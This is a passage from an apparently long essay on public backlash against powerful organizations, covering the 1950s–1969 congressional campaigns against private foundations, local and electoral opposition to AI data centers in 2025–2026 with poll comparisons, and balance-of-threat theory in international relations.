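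Cox's committee sent long questionnaires to the largest foundations and heard 40 witnesses. It questioned Rockefeller Foundation grants to 25 people and organizations, out of nearly 29,000 grants the foundation had made. Its final report, in January 1953, largely cleared foundations and praised their work.

Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican, thought the earlier committee had been too lenient and persuaded the House to investigate again. He objected to the Rockefeller Foundation's support for Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behavior, and he hoped to embarrass Dwight Eisenhower's wing of his party. Reece ended the hearings before the foundations could respond to the accusations in person, and only three of his committee's five members signed the final report. It recommended limiting foundations' lifespans and political activity, but Congress did little in response.

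These investigations took up a great deal of foundations' time and led them to check grant recipients more carefully. They also suggest that accusing a rich organization of disloyalty can be easier than passing a law against it. Roscoe Pound, a former dean of Harvard Law School, said his only fear was that the foundations would become "sterile."

### Patman and the tax shelters

Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat who had spent decades fighting banks and chain stores, began a more effective campaign against foundations in 1961. He cared less about what foundations believed than about how their donors used them. He asked why ordinary families should pay more tax so that rich ones could pay less.

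Tax advisers had been recommending foundations to business owners. *Business Week* wrote in 1960 that the real motive behind most of them was "keeping control of wealth (even while the wealth itself is given away)." Suppose a man owns a company worth $10 million and his heirs will owe a 50% estate tax. They may have to sell half the company to pay the $5 million. If he first gives 60% of the shares to a foundation that his family runs, his estate is worth only $4 million and owes $2 million. The heirs can sell 20% of the company to pay the tax, keep the other 20%, and vote the foundation's 60%, so the family still controls 80%. The gift also reduces the owner's income tax.

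Patman was careless with numbers. He said the number of foundations had grown from 12,295 in 1952 to 45,124 in 1960, but he had included hospitals, museums and other tax-exempt groups. A research library put the true number below 12,500. He was also unpopular with the committees that write tax law. Troyer (2000), in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, recalls that congressional staff told the Treasury to mention him as little as possible in its own study of foundations, because his name would hurt its proposals.

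Thomas Troyer, a Treasury lawyer, helped draft that study, which the department sent to Congress in 1965. Officials surveyed about 1,300 foundations and found serious abuses at a minority of them. The foundations held 213 stakes of at least 20% in businesses, and about half of these stakes had produced no income that year. Among stakes of at least 50%, over 70% had produced none. Donors had received tax deductions for giving away these stakes, but charities were getting nothing from them.

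The Treasury rejected Patman's claim that foundations had dangerous economic power and his demand for a limit on their lifespans. It recommended banning financial deals between foundations and their donors, requiring foundations to spend a minimum amount each year, and limiting their ownership of businesses. Congress did not act on these proposals for four years.

### The Tax Reform Act of 1969

In January 1969, Treasury Secretary Joseph Barr told Congress that 21 people with incomes of more than $1 million had paid no income tax in 1967. The House Ways and Means Committee scheduled hearings on tax reform and made foundations the first topic.

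Fishman (2020), in *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty*, calls the hearings a public relations disaster for foundations. Patman, the first witness, mocked the banking family behind one foundation for spending tax-free dollars on the study of medieval tombstones in Bosnia. The next day, John Rooney, a congressman from Brooklyn, described how his challenger, Frederick Richmond, would visit a church or community group during the campaign and announce a grant to it from his own foundation. Rooney warned his colleagues that the same would probably happen in their districts.

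McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, testified on the third day of the hearings. Less than a week before they began, the *New York Times* had reported that Ford had given $131,000 to eight former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy, who had been assassinated in 1968. The grants paid for up to a year of travel and study. Bundy called them educational, but John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican, thought they looked more like severance pay.

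Committee members also asked about a 1967 grant to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights organization. The chapter had registered voters in Black neighborhoods shortly before Carl Stokes narrowly won election as the city's first Black mayor. Bundy said that Ford had never considered how a registration campaign might affect a particular candidate, and few members seem to have believed him. One said afterwards that he had arrived "basically friendly to the foundations" and left thinking that someone needed to humble them.

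According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Bundy later told an interviewer that he had been tired and that good humor was the most important thing with congressmen. Other witnesses did no better. John D. Rockefeller 3rd, the founder's grandson, said he had given away enough since 1961 to owe no income tax but had voluntarily paid 5% to 10%, while most people in the room had to pay much more. Witness after witness denied that foundations had any serious problem, which made the committee angrier.

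In May, Justice Abe Fortas resigned from the Supreme Court after the public learned that the family foundation of a financier under criminal investigation had agreed to pay him $20,000 a year for life.

President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on December 30, 1969. The table gives Troyer's account of what led to the Act's main rules on foundations.

| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| No financial deals between a foundation and its donors or managers | The Treasury study |
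| Spend all income each year, and at least 6% of investment assets | The Treasury study, which had suggested 3% to 3.5% |
| Together with its insiders, own no more than about 20% of a business | The Treasury study |
| No spending to influence a specific election | Rooney's testimony |
| Fair, approved procedures for travel and study grants to individuals | Ford's grants to Kennedy's aides |
| Fund voter registration only through nonpartisan groups active in at least five states and over more than one election | Ford's Cleveland grant |
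| Track how certain recipients spend their grants | Ford's grants to a school experiment in New York |
| A 4% tax on investment income | General distrust of foundations |
| Smaller deductions for donors who give shares or property that have risen in value | General distrust of foundations |

The act also restricted lobbying and replaced the usual penalty, loss of tax exemption, with a series of fines that officials were more likely to use.

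Several harsher proposals failed. Patman wanted to end foundations' tax exemption altogether. The House voted for a 7.5% tax on their investment income, but the final law set it at 4%. Senator Albert Gore Sr. wanted to limit foundations to 25 years. The Senate Finance Committee agreed only to end their tax benefits after 40 years, and the full Senate rejected even that, 69 to 15.

### Politics or financial abuse?

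Troyer disputes a Bundy biography's claim that Congress "proceeded to punish Bundy" for his politics and his unapologetic manner. In 1950, when Bundy was teaching at Harvard, the House voted to ban financial deals between foundations and their donors, though the Senate weakened the bill. The most important rules of 1969 closely followed the Treasury's study, and the committee had welcomed the study's proposals before Bundy spoke.

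Fishman agrees with Troyer that most of the significant changes came from the study or from older concerns. His agreement helps because Troyer worked on the study and might exaggerate its influence, while Fishman had no such stake. Troyer's evidence for the political half of the table is weaker, because the official explanation of the law did not name Ford's grants and he relied partly on what congressional staff told him and others at the time.

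Financial abuse can't explain everything in the law. Congress said the tax on investment income would help pay for supervising foundations, but the money went into general revenue. Congress gave no specific reason for reducing donors' deductions. Troyer himself attributes both measures to distrust, which had grown during the hearings. Abuse also doesn't easily explain the timing, because foundations behaved much the same in 1969 as in 1965. Between those years, the public had grown angrier about tax avoidance, and the Ford Foundation had moved into voter registration and school politics.

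Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, suspected another motive. He told the Senate that white groups had used foundations for years, and that Congress was changing the rules just as Black Americans began to benefit. The voter registration rule supports his suspicion, because many of the most powerful committee chairmen were Southerners whose seats depended partly on keeping Black people from voting. But the rules on business holdings and financial deals mainly affected rich white families.

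I think documented abuse explains most of the law's requirements, while politics helps explain why Congress finally acted and went further than the Treasury had proposed. Either alone would probably have had less effect. The Treasury's evidence had led to no law in four years, and the accusations of the 1950s, which had little evidence behind them, had led to none either.

After the law passed, donors created far fewer foundations. Fishman blames this mainly on the smaller deductions and the limit on business holdings, rather than on the rules that Ford's grants prompted. The law made foundations more open, but it also encouraged some donors to use donor-advised funds instead. These are accounts at a public charity that let donors recommend grants without running a foundation, and they generally reveal less about who is paying for what.

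### Which foundations escaped

Nearly all foundations depend on one fortune and answer to neither voters nor customers, which helps explain why Congress treated them more harshly than universities and churches. A university has alumni, faculty and accreditors who may notice if a donor uses it for private purposes, but the only people watching a family foundation may be the family and its lawyer. Because nearly all foundations share these features, they can't explain why critics attacked some and ignored others.

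Foundations also had few defenders, considering how much money they gave away. The main labor federation, the AFL-CIO, considered them tax shelters, and state universities resented their preference for elite private colleges. A&P had won over unions and farmers before Congress voted on its future, but the foundations began organizing support only after the House committee had turned against them.

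Taking part in elections was especially dangerous for foundations. Olson's theory predicts that small groups organize easily when each member has a lot to lose, and few groups fit that description better than the members of Congress, who already meet every week and can change the law themselves. Rooney's case alone was enough to bring about a new rule, even though he had won his primary.

Secrecy had a similar effect in the farm program and the Fortas affair, because people wondered why nobody had told them. But openness did not prevent attacks. The Rockefeller Foundation had published detailed annual reports for decades when Cox accused it of helping communists. The reports probably helped it answer him.

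Most foundations escaped attack because they were small. In the early 1960s, fewer than half had assets of more than $50,000. But wealth alone does not seem to provoke a campaign. The Lilly Endowment, which has more than $60 billion, is larger than the Ford Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Foundations combined. It gives mainly to religion, education and its home state of Indiana, and national politicians rarely mention it.

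A foundation that sticks to uncontroversial work can still attract distrust, because it can't always predict which of its causes will become political. The Rockefeller Foundation's medical projects in China became a liability once the communists won. In a May 2020 poll by Yahoo News and YouGov, 44% of Republicans believed that Bill Gates, whose foundation is a leading funder of vaccines, wanted to use vaccination to implant tracking chips in people.

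### Pressure on foundations since 2025

In a 2022 survey by Independent Sector, an association of charities and foundations, 56% of American adults expressed high trust in nonprofits but only 34% in philanthropy. The figure for philanthropy was almost as low in 2020, which casts doubt on Fishman's claim in January of that year that private foundations had largely escaped the distrust of 1969. Low trust does not necessarily mean hostility, since people who know little about foundations may give them a middling score. Because trust was already low in 2020, a sudden loss of it is unlikely to explain why federal pressure increased so much in 2025.

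In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to propose investigations of diversity programs at large organizations, including foundations with at least $500 million in assets. In May, the House voted to raise the tax on foundations' investment income from 1.39% to as much as 10% for the largest. Conservative philanthropists opposed the increase along with liberal ones because it would have applied to both, and the Senate dropped it. The final law did raise a similar tax on the richest private universities, from 1.4% to as much as 8%, beginning in 2026.

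The administration could be more selective than Congress. In August 2025, Trump said Soros and his son should face racketeering charges. After the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September, Vice President J. D. Vance criticized the tax benefits of the Ford and Open Society foundations. In a memorandum, Trump then ordered terrorism task forces to investigate those who fund political violence and the Internal Revenue Service to make sure that no tax-exempt group was financing it. The *New York Times* reported that a senior Justice Department official had asked several federal prosecutors to plan investigations of Open Society. The foundation said it did not support violence and called the accusations politically motivated.

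These attacks fit the political account of 1969 much better than Troyer's. Officials accused foundations of funding disorder and said little about donors enriching themselves. They also concentrated on a few foundations that support liberal causes, whereas the 1969 rules apply to every private foundation. Since 1998, federal law has prohibited the president and vice president from asking the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer, but the ban does not cover requests to the Justice Department for a criminal investigation.

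## Costs imposed on people who had no say: the populist backlash

Opposition to AI in the United States has become a form of populism, meaning politics that presents ordinary people as wronged by a self-serving elite. Many Americans can name a way AI may hurt them, such as a higher electricity bill, noise near their home or a lost job, whereas few could name any harm from a foundation's grants. The first large target of this opposition was the data center, a warehouse of computers on which companies train and run AI models. A data center is easier to oppose than an AI model because it needs land, power and usually the approval of a local board, so its neighbors know whom to blame and which meeting to attend.

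### A fight in Arizona

In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3 to 2 to sell 290 acres near Tucson to Beale Infrastructure, a developer planning a $3.6 billion data center complex called Project Blue. Local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and would not say which company would use the complex. Arizona Luminaria, a local news site, found an old county memo that identified the company as Amazon Web Services.

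Beale also needed the city of Tucson to annex the site and supply it with water. Residents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition and filled public meetings that summer. They objected to the project's secrecy, its water use in a desert, and the chance that other customers would pay for its electricity supply. Beale promised jobs, tax revenue and a pipeline for recycled wastewater. In August the city council voted unanimously against the project.

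Beale then changed the design to use far less water and signed a contract with the local electric utility, which state regulators approved in December 2025. The opponents had won at the city level, but they had less influence over the state officials who ruled on the power supply.

Local victories are often partial. In Birmingham, Alabama, residents and environmental advocates complained that large data centers brought noise and heavy demands on utilities but very little benefit. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) reports that the city council held a hearing on March 3, 2026, and unanimously paused new applications for 180 days. The pause covered only facilities of 20 megawatts or more, and it exempted two projects that were already seeking permits.

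Secrecy and subsidies also angered people in Waterloo, Iowa. Miklian reports that residents pushed the council to pause new projects after discovering that the city had offered a developer tax cuts and land for a dollar.

The worry about electricity bills has some basis. Data centers need new power lines, and utilities often spread the cost over all their customers. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists found 130 transmission projects approved in seven states in 2024 whose only purpose was to connect private data centers.

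### How far the opposition has spread

Miklian counted 603 local restrictions on data centers in 445 counties from January 2017 to October 2026, 534 of them adopted in 2026. About 27% of counties with a known data center project had at least one restriction. That is a high rate, considering that activists protested only 35% of Wal-Mart's proposed stores, and a protest is easier to achieve than a restriction. More than half of the counties with restrictions had no recorded project, so many councils were acting on what they had heard from elsewhere.

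The exact total is uncertain. The compilers of the underlying list had marked 234 of the 603 entries for further checking. *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash* (2026), a column in the conservative *Daily Signal*, cites another database that had confirmed 127 bans in 40 states by July 2026, only 11 of them permanent.

States have moved more slowly. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in late April 2026 (Route Fifty, *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says*, 2026). In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on state environmental permits for new data centers.

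Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centers for a security consultancy, counted at least 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, worth $130 billion in total (Fortune, 2026). The largest technology companies still planned to spend $725 billion that year, mostly on data centers, so the industry kept growing quickly.

It is harder to show that the restrictions themselves stop construction. Builders had started work on 16% of the projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, compared with 47% of other projects. But developers had announced most of the restricted projects in 2026, too recently to have broken ground on many of them anyway. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points, which chance could explain. Developers had cancelled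 24 of the 110 restricted projects, 10 of them before the restriction passed.

Construction was rarest where a council acted before any recorded protest. Builders had started one of the 39 projects in those places, compared with 17 of the 71 in counties where opponents had already organized. A permit application gives residents something definite to fight, but a pause on new applications comes too late to affect one already filed. The higher rate of construction where opponents had organized therefore does not mean that protest helps developers.

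### What the polls asked

Pollsters agree that more Americans oppose a data center in their area than support one, but their estimates of the opposition range from under half to three quarters. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports one of the highest figures. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), based on a poll the think tank conducted with the research firm Public First, reports the lowest recent one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers two surveys that used the same question. TechRadar (2026) describes a poll for Heatmap, an energy and climate news site.

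| Poll | Sample | What people were asked about | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Adult citizens | New data centers in your area | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup, March 2–18, 2026 | Adults | AI data centers in your local area | 71% | About 25% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in your area | 61% | 14% |
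| ITIF, August 8–12, 2026 | 2,007 adults | A new data center in your community | 46% | 26% |
| Heatmap, mid-August 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | A data center near your community | 75% | About 15% |

Gallup and Annenberg polled at almost the same time in March, but their results differ by 22 points. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did so in its summer survey. Very few people were undecided in Gallup's poll, and its question mentioned AI. Comparing one pollster's spring figure with another's summer figure could therefore produce a misleading trend.

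Support for local data centers fell steeply in polls that repeated the same question. *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (Change Research, 2026) reports that 51% of voters supported building data centers in their local area in March 2025 and 26% opposed it. By December, 36% supported it and 52% opposed it, and by April 2026 about a quarter supported it and 65% opposed it.

*Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports the largest survey, which the Pew Research Center conducted among 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9. Since January, the share who considered data centers mostly bad for the environment had risen from 39% to 54%, for home energy costs from 38% to 50%, and for the quality of life nearby from 30% to 49%. Many people were still unsure or had heard little about data centers, so these opinions could change again.

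### Data centers, AI and the companies behind it

Someone can object to a data center without objecting to AI. When Gallup asked opponents of data centers in April 2026 to explain why in their own words, half mentioned the resources the centers use, such as water and energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Most of the remaining answers concerned AI. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) reports similar results from a Fox News poll in July, in which energy and water were the leading reasons and dislike of AI was far behind.

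More people cite AI when pollsters supply the reasons. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) gave 1,000 people a list of things they might consider if a company proposed a data center nearby. Higher energy or water prices came first with 59%, and the environment second with 50%, but 44% chose job losses from AI or automation, and 37% chose AI changing society for the worse. A list reminds people of worries they might not have mentioned, so these figures probably overstate how often people think of AI first, while open questions understate how many consider it at all.

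People may also be wrong about their own reasons. In a November 2025 survey of 1,000 people, Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, instead asked how a large facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. He then estimated how closely each belief was associated with support for a data center (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026).

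People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than people who expected higher ones. About half of that difference disappeared once Ansolabehere accounted for their other beliefs. Expectations about the quality of life were nearly three times as important as anything else. However, people who dislike the idea of a data center for any reason will probably also say it would make life worse, so this answer may partly reflect their opposition rather than explain it.

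The ITIF poll comes closer to isolating the effect of AI on support because it varied the purpose of the building. Asked about building more data centers in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favor and 24% against. For data centers that train AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against, which put net support 20 points lower. Some respondents may have known that AI data centers tend to be larger and use more power, but that can't explain why office space for a new AI laboratory, which needs little water, also had less net support than data centers for banking.

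The poll's sponsor, ITIF, has a point of view. Its president used the results to argue that blocking data centers would make the country lose its lead in AI. A finding that people dislike AI in general also reflects less badly on developers than a finding that people object to how developers affect their neighbors. Still, the comparison between banking and AI doesn't depend on ITIF's interpretation.

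Annenberg's surveys suggest that opposition to local data centers is largely separate from pessimism about AI. Opposition rose by 12 points between spring and summer of 2026, but the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years was 39%, about the same as before. The heaviest AI users were much less likely than nonusers to expect a negative effect on the country (29% versus 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% versus 64%).

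According to TechSpot, Andy Masley, a writer who has argued that fears about AI's water use are greatly exaggerated, reviewed the polls and also concluded that people were mainly reacting to local environmental and economic harms. On balance, this seems right about the recent rise in opposition. A constant dislike of AI can't easily explain a 12-point change in four months, unless more people had begun to connect data centers with AI. But it can help explain why data centers were less popular to begin with than warehouses, which also bring traffic and noise but were supported by 44% to 23% in the ITIF poll.

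Distrust of the companies is another motive, and polls rarely separate it from distrust of the technology. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) quotes a protester in Philadelphia who said that "unaccountable tech companies" were expanding their computing services to increase surveillance. She would presumably still object if the companies made their data centers silent and paid for the electricity themselves.

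Concern about inequality is clearer in what people say than in poll results. Participants in research by the think tank Third Way expected data centers to benefit somebody, but not them. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, said that rural Texans had watched officials close their schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers.

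Catastrophic risk, the AI safety movement's main concern, probably accounts for very little of the opposition. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. In Annenberg's summer survey, people were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs.

### The left and the right

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a democratic socialist, has done the most to turn these complaints into a national program. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to freeze data center construction, and he has proposed public ownership of half of the largest AI companies. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone.

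In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the technology. The bill has not become law. Sanders combined the fear of extinction with an older argument about billionaires. This gave the safety movement an ally who has a large following and whose goals go well beyond safety.

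On the right, Steve Bannon, President Trump's chief strategist in 2017, has attacked AI as a project of technology billionaires that threatens workers and humanity. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. Other signers included the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

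Republican candidates mostly limited themselves to data centers. Mike Rogers, the party's nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium in August 2026. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered data centers to protect the electric grid, conserve water and pay their own way. These Republicans were departing from Trump, who strongly supported the industry.

Ordinary voters in both parties agree about data centers more than their leaders do, though not completely. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their area. The gap was wider in a July poll for Politico, which asked about a data center within three miles of home. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that 53% of Kamala Harris's voters were opposed, compared with 33% of Trump's, and that opposition had grown faster among Democrats.

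The two sides agree more on what they oppose than on what they want. Abbott wants data centers to follow his rules, while Sanders wants to halt their construction and have the public own much of the industry. Such a coalition can block a project quite easily because its members can vote no for different reasons, but it would have more trouble agreeing on a law to govern AI.

### Data centers in the 2026 midterms

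On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 places decided 42 ballot questions about data centers, by Miklian's count, and the developers' side lost every one. The side favoring restrictions received between 60% and 88% of the vote. Three quarters of the places had voted for Trump in 2024. Support for restrictions was about 80% in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77% of the two-party vote, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Harris had won 65%.

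Other counts differ slightly. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports one victory for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Citizens started more than half of the measures, so the votes mostly took place where opponents were already organized and expected to win. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the average American town would vote.

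In Ohio, much of the organizing came from Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group of residents opposed to the largest data centers. It helped with proposals to add restrictions to the charters of ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. A local group that has won in one town can share its petition, legal wording and experience with the next, which makes taking part much easier.

Data centers also became an issue in races for higher office. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them, and that Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor Data Center Watch tracked, 32 supported tighter rules and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. Industry-funded super PACs spent millions on the other side, with little effect.

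The elections for Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electric utilities, are the clearest case in which data centers may have affected the outcome. Democrats won two of the five seats in 2025 after campaigning on data centers and utility bills, and a third in 2026 gave them control for the first time since 1996. In Texas, Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat elected agriculture commissioner in 40 years and said his pledge to fight data centers had been critical to his win. Ranchers everywhere had told him they feared for their water.

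Winning politicians are not the best judges of why they won. Democrats did well across the country in 2026, including in races where data centers hardly came up, and most voters did not rank data centers among their top issues. Candidates often mentioned them as one example of the high cost of living. It is safer to say that opposing data centers had become an easy way to show sympathy with voters than that it decided the election.

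The industry responded within days. OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked for "clear rules for how the industry builds." An official of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, warned that towns that refused data centers would miss out on tax revenue.

### Attacks on Sam Altman's home

A few people have gone beyond legal opposition. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people for shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and police released them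 pending investigation.

The first suspect had written online about the risk of human extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Other people in AI safety also condemned the attack. Many social media users, including some posting under their own names, made jokes praising it or offered to pay the attacker's bail.

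The Center for AI Safety had already faced this problem once. It parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, soon after hiring him, after clips circulated of him calling burning down the labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

It is unclear whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely. Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone could think almost anything is justified, but decades of dire warnings from the climate movement have led to few attacks on oil executives. One suspect's writings also don't explain why other people cheered, since few of them seem to have cared about extinction. Their jokes resembled those about the 2024 killing of a health insurance executive and expressed hostility toward rich executives in general.

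### Did voters follow politicians?

Industry supporters often blame the backlash on poor communication. The *Daily Signal* column criticizes AI companies for staying almost silent while opponents define them, and Atlantic Council (2026) calls for "a more compelling narrative." Others blame fear campaigns by activists and politicians. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, told the *New York Times* the opposite, calling the opposition "very much a bottom up, organic movement" that politicians had been slow to notice.

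The timing of the polls supports Greenberg's account of the order of events. In the Change Research surveys, opposition doubled between March and December 2025. Sanders did not call for a national moratorium until that December, and nearly all the local restrictions and most of the campaign advertising came in 2026. Hochul, Abbott and Rogers acted in the summer of 2026, when most voters in several polls were already opposed. David Crowley, the Democrat who won Wisconsin's race for governor, at first opposed any moratorium but changed his mind during the campaign, under pressure from a Republican who attacked him as too soft.

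More than half of Republicans opposed local data centers in Annenberg's summer survey, despite Trump's enthusiasm. This is further evidence that people don't simply take their opinions from politicians.

Politicians may well have sped up the later part of the change, since opposition rose most visibly during the campaign. The timing also doesn't rule out the influence of activists and journalists, who were at work long before the politicians. In Tucson, a coalition and a local news site did a great deal to make people angry, but they did it partly by revealing facts that officials had agreed to keep secret, so it is hard to call their work a campaign of fear.

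Some evidence supports the communication theory. After the Rainey Center, a policy group, told voters that many data centers reuse cooling water for up to ten years, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% said they had become less so. Messages about local benefits and electric grid upgrades had similar effects. But these voters heard only one side, while residents at a public hearing will also hear from opponents. And people often say a favorable message moved them when they have just heard it.

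The industry had gotten its main argument across. In Ansolabehere's survey, nearly two thirds of people believed that a data center would create long-term jobs, and about as many thought it would help the economy grow. Respondents were still evenly divided about having one nearby, and most polls over the following months found opinion getting worse. Better explanations would probably help where people have the facts wrong about water, but they would help less where residents understand the offer and don't like it.

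### Where the backlash is weaker

Public First asked people in 15 large countries whether they supported building more data centers. TechInformed reports that support was lowest in the United States, at 26%. It was 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria, but only about a third in Britain, Germany and France, so Americans are less unusual among rich countries than their last place suggests.

China has had much less visible opposition. Euronews (2026) reports that it had 449 data centers in 2025, compared with 5,427 in the United States, although China's population is about four times as large. GZERO Media reports that 77% of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its environmental harms, the highest share of any country surveyed, and that the one-party system makes it very hard to organize against a project. It is unclear from China's case whether the small number of data centers, the favorable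 public or the limits on protest matter most.

The Netherlands is a better test, because people there can protest freely and have about as many data centers per person as Americans do. In December 2021 the town council of Zeewolde approved a huge Meta data center on farmland. Opponents objected to losing the land and to the share of the country's renewable electricity that Meta would use. The national government paused permits for the largest data centers for nine months, critics of the project won the town's next election, and Meta gave up the plan in 2022. ChatGPT came out later that year, so fear of AI can't have contributed much to the opposition.

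## Threats to a state's authority

The opponents of Meta's data center in Zeewolde needed an election to win control of the town council. A national government that wants to stop a company can act much faster, because it is already organized and can cancel contracts, refuse permits or prosecute. Yet governments leave most large companies alone. Scholars of international relations have spent decades studying the similar problem of when states will resist another state that might dominate them.

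### The strongest state and the most threatening one

States sometimes arm or form alliances to keep another state from dominating them. Scholars call this balancing, as opposed to bandwagoning, which means joining the stronger side. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard statement of balancing theory, thought that power alone was enough to provoke balancing. No world government protects states from one another, so a weak state can't count on a strong one to stay friendly. Waltz wrote that "secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side." Like Ngo on advocacy groups, he expected resistance whatever the powerful party intends.

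The major coalitions of the twentieth century fit this prediction badly, as Walt pointed out in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, and Germany and Austria-Hungary had 19.2%. After Russia left the war and the United States joined, the coalition against Germany had 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defense by about 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, but Western Europe allied with the United States.

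In Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, states balance against whichever state threatens them most. How threatening a state is depends on its population, industry and armed forces, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. Germany was weaker than its enemies combined, but it bordered several of them, had an army built for invasion, and repeatedly attacked other countries.

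Walt first tested the theory on 36 alliances Middle Eastern states made between 1955 and 1979, then turned to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. In 1946 Soviet troops were still occupying northern Iran after the Second World War, and two separatist republics had formed there under Soviet protection. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, at first tried to appease the Soviet Union and brought three members of Iran's communist party into his cabinet. Iranian officials repeatedly asked what help they could expect from the United States, and American diplomats told them to rely on the United Nations. The shah nevertheless had the communists removed from the cabinet on October 17, eleven days before the United States announced it would sell Iran a few million dollars' worth of arms.

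Walt concluded that Iran resisted because the Soviet Union was a dangerous neighbor, and that American promises mattered little. Some historians give more credit to the American ambassador, who had privately urged Iran's leaders to act. In both accounts, Iran sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, because the Soviet Union had sent troops into Iran.

Perceived intentions are the hardest component to test, because scholars who know that a war broke out can easily decide that the attacker's intentions had been obvious. Robert Kaufman argued that Hitler had given ample warning and that the democracies' slow response contradicts the theory. Walt answered that Hitler's aims were unclear until the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, considers this answer convincing. Still, Kaufman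 and Walt had the same evidence and disagreed about how threatening Hitler had looked.

Schweller objects that Walt studied mainly states that wanted to keep what they had. Other states want more, and they may join a rising power to share in its conquests even if nobody is threatening them. Schweller therefore thinks bandwagoning is much more common than Walt suggests. Companies and governments could similarly side with a dominant AI lab because they expect to profit from it.

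Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* argues that more power at first makes a state safer, because it attracts allies and deters enemies. Beyond some threshold, its allies start to fear it more than they fear their common enemies, and neutral states join the other side. Germany, for example, was much stronger in 1908 than in 1887, but less secure. If a state becomes so strong that no coalition could defeat it, the others give up and join it, as Greek cities eventually did with Macedonia and Rome. Fiammenghi defines these thresholds by their effects, so the theory can fit nearly every outcome unless someone can say in advance where they lie.

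### Armies and navies

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compares two kinds of dominant state over the last five centuries. Europe's leading land powers had the largest armies, and included Spain, France and Germany in turn. The leading sea powers had the strongest navies and usually the richest economies, and were Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and finally the United States.

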